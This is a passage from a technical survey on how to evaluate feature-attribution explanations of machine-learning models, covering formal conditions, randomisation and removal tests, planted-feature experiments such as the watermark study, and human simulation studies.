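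Such a repair would probably make Shapley values harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva observe that efficient algorithms exist for ordinary Shapley values on a certain class of logical circuits, but that deciding which features are relevant in those circuits is NP-complete. An efficient algorithm for the repaired values would therefore solve an NP-complete problem efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

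Test B arguably deserves some credit too. Changing the first patient's age would set off the alarm only because test B is positive, so test B helps explain why this patient's output differs from a younger patient's. Logical relevance instead concerns what guarantees the present output, and test B is not needed to explain that. Logical relevance also depends only on the model, so it cannot show whether age is associated with the disease.

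### Explanations between sufficient and necessary

Real models rarely allow a few features to guarantee an output exactly. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) therefore replaces guarantees with averages. Let f_S(x) be the average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest vary. The paper defines two errors:

- sufficiency error: the distance between f_S(x) and the actual prediction;
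- necessity error: the distance between the average output with S removed and the overall average output.

A set of features is necessary in this sense if removing it returns the output to its overall average, which is a different requirement from being able to flip the prediction. For the first patient, removing the set would have to move the output from the prediction of 0 to the overall average of 0.50.

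| Set of features | Sufficiency error | Necessity error |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.50 | 0 |
| Test A | 0.25 | 0 |
| Test B | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Age and test A | 0 | 0.25 |
| Age and test B | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Test A and test B | 0.50 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Age and test A have a necessity error because removing them leaves only test B, which still raises the average to 0.75.

The paper combines the two errors into one,

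α × sufficiency error + (1 − α) × necessity error,

where the user chooses α between 0 and 1 and sets a limit on the number of features. If the combined error is ε, the sufficiency error can be at most ε/α and the necessity error at most ε/(1 − α). With a limit of two features, the best explanation for the first patient is test A alone if α is positive but below ½, and age with test A if α is above ½. Nothing in the mathematics favours one value of α over another.

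The paper also proves that combining two sets of features gives a set that is both sufficient and necessary if one stays sufficient when features are added, the other stays necessary when features are added, and the permitted error is less than half the distance between the prediction and the overall average. Under these conditions, the two sets must share a feature. Otherwise, removing the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set in place, and the output would have to be within the permitted error of both the prediction and the overall average, which is impossible when the error is that small.

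If no error is permitted, the first patient's sufficient set is age and test A, and the necessary set is the two tests, so combining them gives all three features. The full set of features has zero error for both sufficiency and necessity, for any model and input. Without a size limit, a method can therefore satisfy these conditions by marking every feature, as easily as it can satisfy the SAP by marking none.

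A sufficient explanation can even have to include a feature that the SAP excludes. In the earlier two-feature example, the probability of the positive class was 32% given x₁ alone and 99% given x₁ and the suppressor, x₂. If the hidden feature follows its usual relationship to the revealed one, neither feature alone brings the output within 45 percentage points of the prediction. Any reasonably sufficient set must therefore include the suppressor, so no explanation of this prediction can both be sufficient and satisfy the SAP.

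*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different pair of conditions, completeness and soundness. A common test keeps the highest-scoring pixels of an image, replaces the rest with uninformative ones and checks whether the network's output stays about the same. Gupta and colleagues compare this to completeness in logic, where every true statement has a proof. The test neglects soundness, the requirement that false statements have no proof. A patch of a dog photograph might be enough for the network to answer "dog", but if another patch of the same photograph were enough for "cat", the first result would be weak evidence about why the network chose "dog". Their metrics measure both properties, using only the network and its dataset. A method that did well on both could still highlight a suppressor if the network needs it to give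 the right answer.

### Scores that add up but do not predict behaviour

Many users want to know how the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that users cannot reliably infer this from the scores of complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, for flexible models. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

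A loan example shows the idea. An applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is an income of $30,000. Two models of the probability of approval depend only on income:

| Income | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $45,000 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| $50,000 (applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $55,000 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 in both models, but a small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second. Changing the first model's output at $30,000 to 0.90 would change the score to −0.30 without affecting the model's behaviour near $50,000.

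The proof generalises this construction. Choose any behaviour near the input, such as rising, falling or flat, and any score. A model can then follow the chosen behaviour nearby and bend further away until its baseline average produces the chosen score. Two assumptions make this possible:

1. The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in the chosen way nearby and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition.

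The theorem treats the user's inference as a statistical test between two behaviours. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the first is present. Any test that uses only the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin without looking at the model. Both quantities refer to the worst case over all models in the class. So the theorem shows that users have no guarantee of beating random guessing, rather than that they will always fail to beat it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata, but SHAP and integrated gradients do satisfy completeness and linearity. The problem is that satisfying them leaves the user's question open.

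Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. No method clearly beat guessing on images, but those tests changed one pixel at a time, so they may not reflect how well a heatmap identifies a whole region.

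Users can avoid the theorem's limits in several ways. The methods correctly identify the behaviour of a linear model. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input, because it measures exactly those. For larger changes, the user can run the model many times on altered inputs. If the output can change no faster than the input, five random queries detect a 1% change in output within a 5% change in one feature about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a similar guarantee for ten features changing together takes roughly 20,000 queries.

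### One ranking for many models

A second impossibility result concerns retraining. For example, a model may rely mainly on either of the hospital's two identical blood pressure columns, and training again with a different random seed could switch them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have three properties at once:

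- **Faithful:** whenever a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every trained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

A ranking is "complete" here if it orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to whether scores add up. The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Suppose a complete ranking puts the first feature above the second. Stability requires that order for every model, including one that scores the second feature higher. Faithfulness to that model requires the opposite order, which is a contradiction.

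Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. The core theorem requires only that models with opposite rankings exist, but correlated features may not always produce such models. Caraker and colleagues argue that they do when the features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure favours neither, though they describe one step of that argument as informal. Identical columns fit these conditions well. Age and blood pressure are correlated but not interchangeable, so every retrained model might rank them in the same order.

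The problem seems common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their formulas for the size of the problem are less reliable. For boosted decision trees, where each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, the basic formula predicts that if two features have a correlation of 0.9, one will get 5.3 times the importance of the other. In their own simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

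The result does not apply if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the training procedure has a built-in preference for certain features. Otherwise, at least one property must be given up, and Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness by averaging the absolute SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models. The two blood pressure columns would then tie. The average is a sensible summary for a scientist who wants to know what models of this kind tend to learn. But an engineer debugging the one model the hospital uses needs to know which column that model relies on, and the average does not show this. For the engineer, a ranking that changes after retraining may be correct each time, because the model has changed too.

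Stability also doesn't prevent false positives. Haufe and colleagues point out that a method may consistently highlight a suppressor because the suppressor's relationship to the informative feature is stable. Every well-trained hospital model would use age to adjust blood pressure, so age would still have a high score after averaging over 25 of them.

### Sufficient for a stated purpose

None of these conditions works as a general guarantee, but a condition can be sufficient for a narrow purpose. For example, a method that gives zero to exactly the columns a model does not use is sufficient for a developer who wants to delete those columns, although a doctor could not use the same scores to decide what to treat.

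Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to start from the purpose. They propose six steps:

1. Find out what information users and other stakeholders need.
2. Turn those needs into formal requirements and a defined problem.
3. Design methods that solve the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test them on benchmarks with known answers.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

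In their view, most research begins at the third step and looks for uses afterwards. As an example of what the second step can achieve, they cite Karimi and colleagues, who formally defined the problem of finding the smallest real-world changes that would reverse a model's decision. The definition made it possible to prove that solving the problem generally requires complete causal knowledge, which observational data alone cannot supply. A loan applicant who is told what to change by a method without causal information therefore has reason to distrust the advice.

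Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Position*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper on the foundations of explainable AI. They consider faithfulness necessary for most explanations that claim to describe a model, but rarely sufficient. For example, an explanation might correctly show that a different age would reverse a decision, but people can't change their age. They don't consider faithfulness necessary for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output. Unlike Haufe and colleagues, they don't prescribe an order of work. They say researchers can start from an application or a desired property, as long as the definition, the tests and the intended use eventually match.

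Few explainability papers formally define what an explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 such papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing new methods and 11% as formally defining that goal. These figures are approximate, since the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

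Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability differs from deep learning, which advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a good theory of it. Deep learning had a clear measure of success in predictive accuracy, they say, while explainability has no comparable measure. This is a good reason to define the goal early, though experiments on whether explanations help people could also provide a measure.

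A harder objection is that a formal definition can itself be wrong. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can readily validate a formalisation by formal means, and they recommend seeking agreement among teams from several disciplines. The SAP, for example, is precise and testable, and it seemed to capture what users mean by an informative feature, yet it excludes both shapes in the exclusive-or images. Even the developer's simple task can be misinterpreted. If a model splits its weight between the two identical blood pressure columns, it uses both, so a method that correctly finds unused columns would keep both. But a developer who wanted the smallest possible database could delete one and retrain the model with no loss of accuracy.

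## Functional tests of an attribution method

Formal results describe what a method does on every model that meets their assumptions. A hospital, for example, has one network and needs to know whether a method's heatmaps describe that network correctly. Researchers can test this by randomizing the network's weights and checking whether the heatmap changes, deleting the features the heatmap marks and checking whether the output changes, or planting a feature whose role they already know and checking whether the heatmap reflects it.

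### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new heatmap with the original for the same image. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

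Both tests check a necessary condition. A map that stays the same after the weights are destroyed cannot help a developer find faults in them.

Plain gradients changed in both tests, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative entries to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

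Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. On a large image network, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Integrated gradients multiply the averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so the shape of the image enters the map whatever the weights are. A user who looked only at which pixels were bright could easily miss that the network no longer worked.

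The label test is weaker than the weight test. The covariance between each feature and the target does not depend on the network, so it fails the weight test, but it passes the label test because shuffling the labels drives every covariance towards zero.

### Why a map may stay the same

A map that barely changes between a trained and an untrained network doesn't prove that the attribution method ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the example of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on a blank background. An untrained network may respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else, while a trained network responds to it because the digit determines the label. Even a perfect method could therefore produce similar maps for both.

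They therefore designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks ought to rely on different pixels. In one, they erased the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition. In a third, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label.

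The evidence consists of example maps, not measurements, but a few examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the network. They don't show that the method is safe to use on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed when a whole network was destroyed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested pass it.

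*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives further reasons, based on how networks are built, why a correct map can stay similar after randomisation. When a tester randomises only the top layers, the lower layers still work. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a correct map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer. Randomising one layer of such a network left its outputs correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

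The choice of similarity measure can also determine the result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a method called SplitLRP by reinitialising the last three layers of an image network. It reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps before and after, but a structural similarity of only about 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests explanations of networks for medical images, one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.96 after full randomisation. Yet its top tenth of image patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 11%, compared with 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for maps without negative scores, because even two maps of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

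### Noise that passes

A pass can mislead as well. One common measure, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a constant. A value near zero means that the map changed, which counts as success. Two maps of unrelated random noise have zero covariance, so the factor is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance cannot be negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected similarity. A method that outputs noise therefore gets an excellent score, and the plain gradient may owe part of its success to being noisy.

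*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) proposes two repairs. One reduces the influence of noise by sampling. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes after full randomisation, instead of comparing maps. A noise generator should fail the second test, because its maps are equally complex before and after randomisation. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original requirement that explanations respond to the model's parameters and changes only how to measure that response. Neither repair deals with tasks like MNIST, where a trained and an untrained network may respond to the same pixels.

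A designer can also build a method specifically to pass the randomisation test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies the product of gradient and input so that randomising any layer removes the outline of a bird from the map. This fixes a real fault, but it gives no evidence that the map for the intact network was correct.

### Removing what the map marks

Removal tests check whether the marked features affect the output. "Removing" a pixel usually means replacing it with a neutral value.

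| Test | Procedure | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, or deletion | Replace the highest-scoring features first | Output falls quickly |
| Lowest-first deletion | Replace the lowest-scoring features first | Output falls slowly |
| Insertion | Start from a blank input and restore the highest-scoring features first | Output rises quickly |
| Remove and retrain | Replace the highest-scoring features in the training data and train a new model | Accuracy falls a lot |
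| Comprehensiveness | Delete a selected set of words | Output falls a lot |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the selected words | Output falls little |
| Infidelity | Perturb the input at random and compare the change in output with the change the scores predict | Small squared difference |

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports a typical example of a method passing functional tests. Across 30 sales series, hiding parts of the input in order of their attribution scores changed the forecast much faster than hiding them in random order. Restoring them in order of their scores also recovered the forecast faster. The scores therefore contain information about which parts of the input affect the forecast, though a random order is an easy baseline to beat.

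In the two-feature example, x₁ contains the signal, and x₂ is a suppressor that only lets the classifier subtract noise. Wilming and colleagues derived how much the squared error rises in such tests when each feature is missing (replaced by its average of zero) or shuffled across cases.

| Change to the input | Squared error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | – |
| x₁ missing | 1.25 | 1.02 |
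| x₂ (suppressor) missing | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| x₁ shuffled | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| x₂ (suppressor) shuffled | 0.74 | 0.51 |

An attribution matches the effects of removal only if it gives the suppressor about a quarter of the score it gives x₁. The SAP requires a score of zero for the suppressor, so an attribution that satisfies the SAP cannot match them. The test suits a developer who wants to know what the classifier uses, but it favours the wrong methods for a scientist looking for features associated with the target.

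A test that removes features one after another can reverse the incentive. Suppose the data also include a random record number that the classifier ignores. Ranking A is x₁, x₂, record number. Ranking B is x₁, record number, x₂, and comes from a method that scores both x₂ and the record number zero, so the order of those two is arbitrary.

| Ranking and order of deletion | Error after one deletion | After two | After three |
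|---|---|---|---|
| A, highest first | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, highest first | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| A, lowest first | 0.23 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| B, lowest first | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

In highest-first deletion, a better attribution raises the error faster, so B scores better. After x₁ is deleted, x₂ contributes only noise, so deleting it lowers the error. In lowest-first deletion, a better attribution raises the error more slowly, so A scores better. Removal tests therefore favour marking suppressors when a single feature is deleted, but not in every sequence of deletions.

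### Unnatural inputs

A photograph with a thousand pixels replaced by grey is unlike anything in the training data. If the output changes, the network may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of image.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, replacing deleted pixels in turn with noise, constant values, local averages and several other substitutes. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly with the replacement used.

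They prove that this happens even for linear models. Take the model 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.1, 0.9). Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 0.3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 0.9, so the best ranking puts x₂ first. Adding noise to x₁ changes the output three times as much as adding the same noise to x₂, so the best ranking for noise puts x₁ first. The product of gradient and input is optimal when features are set to zero, and the plain gradient is optimal when noise is added.

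Insertion gave steadier rankings, but for a bad reason. The test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and 80% of the score accumulates while the image is still far from normal. According to Picard and colleagues, the highest-scoring methods are those that make the image look familiar again in the fewest steps.

A good replacement for removed pixels would take away information without making the image strange, and none of the existing replacements tested did both. A proposed alternative is to compute an image for each network that produces no activation in the layer before the output. This improves the trade-off but doesn't settle which replacement is correct, because a pixel's importance always depends on what it is compared with.

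Remove-and-retrain handles strange inputs by training a new model on the altered data. Tomsett and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of computation and cannot assess an individual map. It also tests a different model from the one the user wants to understand. If the hospital's model uses one of two identical blood pressure columns, an attribution that correctly marks that column would fail the test, because the retrained model could use the other.

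Correct heatmaps can fail in a similar way. When a T or an L determines the class, blanking out exactly those pixels leaves a hole of the same shape, and the new network can learn to recognise the hole. Retraining also doesn't stop the test from favouring suppressors. In the two-feature example, accuracy still falls from 97% to 87% when a new classifier is trained without x₂.

### When removal tests disagree

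Tomsett and colleagues compared several removal metrics on one network that classified small photographs. When they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, the product of gradient and input scored best if they replaced pixels with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they used random colours. When they deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, the product of gradient and input was the worst method, and an edge detector, which does not use the model at all, was one of the two best. A good removal score therefore does not prove that a map depends on the model.

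The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance-level agreement. Values below 0.65 are often treated as unreliable, and the highest value in the experiment was 0.48. The method with the best average score may therefore give a poor map for a particular patient. They studied a single network and dataset, and present the result as an example of what can go wrong rather than an estimate for all networks.

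Some disagreements between criteria come from their definitions and would remain even with perfect measurement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. To illustrate this for two of them, suppose a model gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or both "well" and "made", and 0.1 otherwise. The review reads "not bad, well made".

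| Selected words | Output with only these words | Output without them | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| not, well | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first selection is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. Deleting the second breaks both phrases, but it is useless on its own. Each selection does better on one measure and worse on the other, and both measures are working as intended.

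Shanklin and colleagues argue that "accurately represents the model" leaves open what claim about the model to read from the explanation, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. The setting in which the explanation is used can justify some of these choices. In the United States, a lender who rejects an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues reconstructed the test implicit in one bank's procedure for selecting those reasons, and found that the rules and purpose of the notice support some of the choices in that test but leave others unresolved. This approach is more useful to an auditor than searching for a single correct metric, though auditors could still disagree about the unresolved choices.

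A metric loses value as evidence once someone designs a method to maximise it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the insertion score minus the deletion score, so a high score mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The study also uses other measures, including the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class.

### Stable maps

Robustness metrics measure how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. A map can be stable without explaining anything, since one that never changes is perfectly stable. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) gives a less trivial example, in which randomising more layers of an image network sharply raised infidelity but barely changed max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map under small input changes.

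Low stability is hard to interpret too. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual metrics fail to separate weaknesses of the attribution method from those of the network. In one example, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of at most 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. An explanation should change when the prediction does. They propose comparing attribution maps only between nearby inputs that get almost the same score for the predicted class, and train a generative network to find such inputs.

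Even this version can penalise a correct explanation. The hospital alarm from the section on formal conditions uses test A for patients over 65 and test B for everyone else. If two patients aged 65 and 66 are positive on both tests, the alarm sounds for both, but it depends on test B for the 65-year-old and test A for the 66-year-old. Their exact Shapley values differ too, because the test the alarm depends on scores 3/8 and the other scores 1/8. A method that gave both patients the same scores would look more robust but miss this difference.

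### The watermark experiment

Researchers can instead decide in advance which feature is informative and build the data around it. *Feature salience* uses this approach to re-examine a 2019 result from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who reported that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in one class, and the case became a standard example of how heatmaps reveal shortcuts. Supporting that conclusion also requires knowing what the heatmaps look like when the watermark is unrelated to the class.

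The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and laid a pale, translucent logo over the upper part of some of them. They trained networks in three settings:

- *Confounded:* 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have the watermark.
- *Balanced:* half of the dogs and half of the cats have it.
- *No watermark:* none of the training images has it.

Each setting had 25 networks, from five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives their AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 0.5.

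| Training setting | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row confirms that the confounded networks relied on the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated a dog.

The researchers then explained every test image with and without the watermark, using five methods: integrated gradients, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, a forerunner of Guided Backprop. For each map, they calculated the watermark's relative importance by dividing the average absolute score inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image. A value of 2 means that watermark pixels scored twice the image's average. The first three columns of numbers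 show the mean relative importance for cat pictures with the watermark, by training setting. The last two cover both kinds of animal and show how much of the variance in relative importance each factor explained.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark | Explained by the watermark's presence | Explained by its informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 45% | 2% |
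| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 54% | 3% |

"Informativeness" is the difference between the confounded and balanced settings. The watermark area got high scores in every setting when the image contained a watermark, and the highest scores came from networks trained on images without watermarks. The same area scored close to 1 when the watermark was absent. Even a Laplace edge filter gave the watermark a score of 1.79. Moving the watermark to random positions produced similar results.

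The researchers also reversed the colour code, storing black as 1 and white as 0. This leaves the picture unchanged, and the networks classified about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark area scored lower with the watermark than without it. Integrated gradients did the same in two of the three settings. An all-zeros baseline probably explains much of the integrated gradients result, because pale pixels are far from zero under the usual code and close to zero under the reversed one.

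In a second study, the researchers took a set of 30,000 pictures and darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The AUROC of networks trained on this set fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness became uninformative. Every method except Deconvolution gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of how the researchers had trained the network.

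They conclude that the visual prominence of a feature drives these attributions, largely independently of the model. The claim about prominence is well supported for the networks and methods they tested. A user with one network and one heatmap could not tell an informative watermark from a meaningless one. The claim that the model matters little is less secure. Networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, with AUROC falling from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced images. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, so under the functional definition it was correct to assign it some importance. The balanced networks may likewise have used watermark pixels to subtract the logo from the animal underneath.

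The analysis also used absolute scores, which discard sign, the part of the scores that changed most in Adebayo and colleagues' test of integrated gradients. Signed scores might separate a network that treats the watermark as evidence for "dog" from one that doesn't. The results did differ slightly but consistently between settings. LRP-αβ averaged 2.11 for confounded networks and 1.77 for balanced ones. A researcher with many images and a comparison network could detect that difference, but a hospital checking its only network would have nothing to compare it with.

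### Checking that the model uses the planted feature

A network may not use a feature planted in its data, as with the second corner in the linear XAI-TRIS task. Before judging the map, the tester can check whether the network relies on the feature by changing only that feature and recording how the output changes. The AUROC figures provide a similar check for whole groups of networks. For a single photograph, the tester would add or remove the watermark and compare the two outputs.

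Another option is to design the task so that the network must use the intended features to do well. Yona and Greenfeld note that they know the correct maps for their two-object images only because high accuracy requires using one object and ignoring the other. Gradients and Guided Backprop did well on these images, which seems to conflict with the watermark results. One possible reason is that the two objects were often separate, whereas the translucent watermark could lie over the animal, so a network could not simply ignore that part of the image.

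Text makes such interventions easier, because a tester can insert or delete a single word. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022), Bastings and colleagues planted artificial shortcuts in text-classification data and tested whether attribution methods ranked the planted words highest, using the language model BERT and an older type of network. Some of the most popular configurations of these methods did badly even on the simplest shortcuts, and the researchers recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model. GECOBench (2025), by Wilming and colleagues, uses sentences in which changes of grammatical gender determine the class, so the relevant words are known. Attributions for BERT improved when the researchers retrained more of its layers, especially the one that turns words into numbers. A method's score may therefore not carry over from one version of a language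 model to another.

### Passing one test and failing another

Binder and colleagues found that randomisation and removal tests gave sharply conflicting results. Guided Backprop and several variants of LRP did badly in tests that randomised the model's weights, but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in tests that covered parts of the image with blurred patches. *qZACH-ViT* reports a similar pattern for two other methods and treats their strong removal scores with caution.

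The two-feature example also shows that the scrambling and planted-suppressor tests are independent. Suppose random weights of 0.20 and 0.98 replace the classifier's weights of 0.70 and −0.71.

| Explanation | Trained classifier: x₁, x₂ | Scrambled classifier: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70, −0.71 | 0.20, 0.98 |
| Covariance with the target | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Pattern (covariance with the output) | 0.91, 0 | 0.86, 0.59 |

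The gradient passes only the scrambling test, and the covariance with the target passes only the suppressor test. Pattern passes both but fails a removal test on the exclusive-or rule. It assigns zero to both features, although deleting either one lowers a perfect model's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

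## Human-subject studies of understanding

Functional tests don't involve the people who read attributions. A heatmap could pass all of them, and a doctor who reads it could still be unable to predict what the model will do with the next patient. Only experiments with people can show whether readers learn a model's behaviour from a correct attribution, and how much an incorrect one hinders that learning.

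### From a correct map to a correct prediction

To get from a heatmap to the model's rule, a reader has to look at the marked region, work out which property of it matters, connect that property with one of the model's answers, and recognise it in a new case. A correct map guarantees help only with the first step, as the heatmap of brain lesions illustrated.

The map may also answer a different question from the one the reader has. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues observe in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers have not agreed on what such maps are for or which user questions they should answer.

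Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, tests whether a reader has managed all the steps. Participants usually study some of the model's decisions first. A related task, counterfactual simulation, shows them an input, its output and an explanation, and asks what the output would be if the input were different. In the hospital example, changing the 70-year-old patient's age to 60 in the record would raise the risk score from 0.30 to 0.40. A participant shown an attribution of zero for age, as the SAP requires, would probably answer that the score would stay the same.

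Researchers also apply these tasks to language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare feature attributions put into words with the reasons the models give for their answers.

Simulation tasks are easy to get wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built their study to avoid four problems:

- An explanation can give away the answer. LIME, for instance, comes with a predicted probability. In forward simulation, they therefore tested people on inputs that had no explanations attached.
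- People may predict the model well without help, so a study needs a baseline without explanations. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants already reproduced the model's behaviour well before they saw any explanations, which then brought no general benefit.
- If the model is usually right, people can score well by giving the true answer. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs.
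- If people may skip inputs, the score favours explanations that cover only a few cases. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input.

### An experiment that varied correctness

Most studies compare existing attribution methods, which differ in much more than correctness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead set the correctness of heatmaps directly.

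The researchers generated curves of 200 time points. Each curve was a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, with an extra bump 30 points long at a random position. An upward bump made the curve Class A and a downward one made it Class B. The random walk produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so the bump was hard to find without help. A simulated AI replaced a real model and always classified the curve by its bump, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct heatmap should mark.

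They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw heatmaps centred on the bump. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the bump by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 training curves, with feedback after each, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. The heatmap stayed visible during the test, but its position was unrelated to the class, so it couldn't reveal the answer. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

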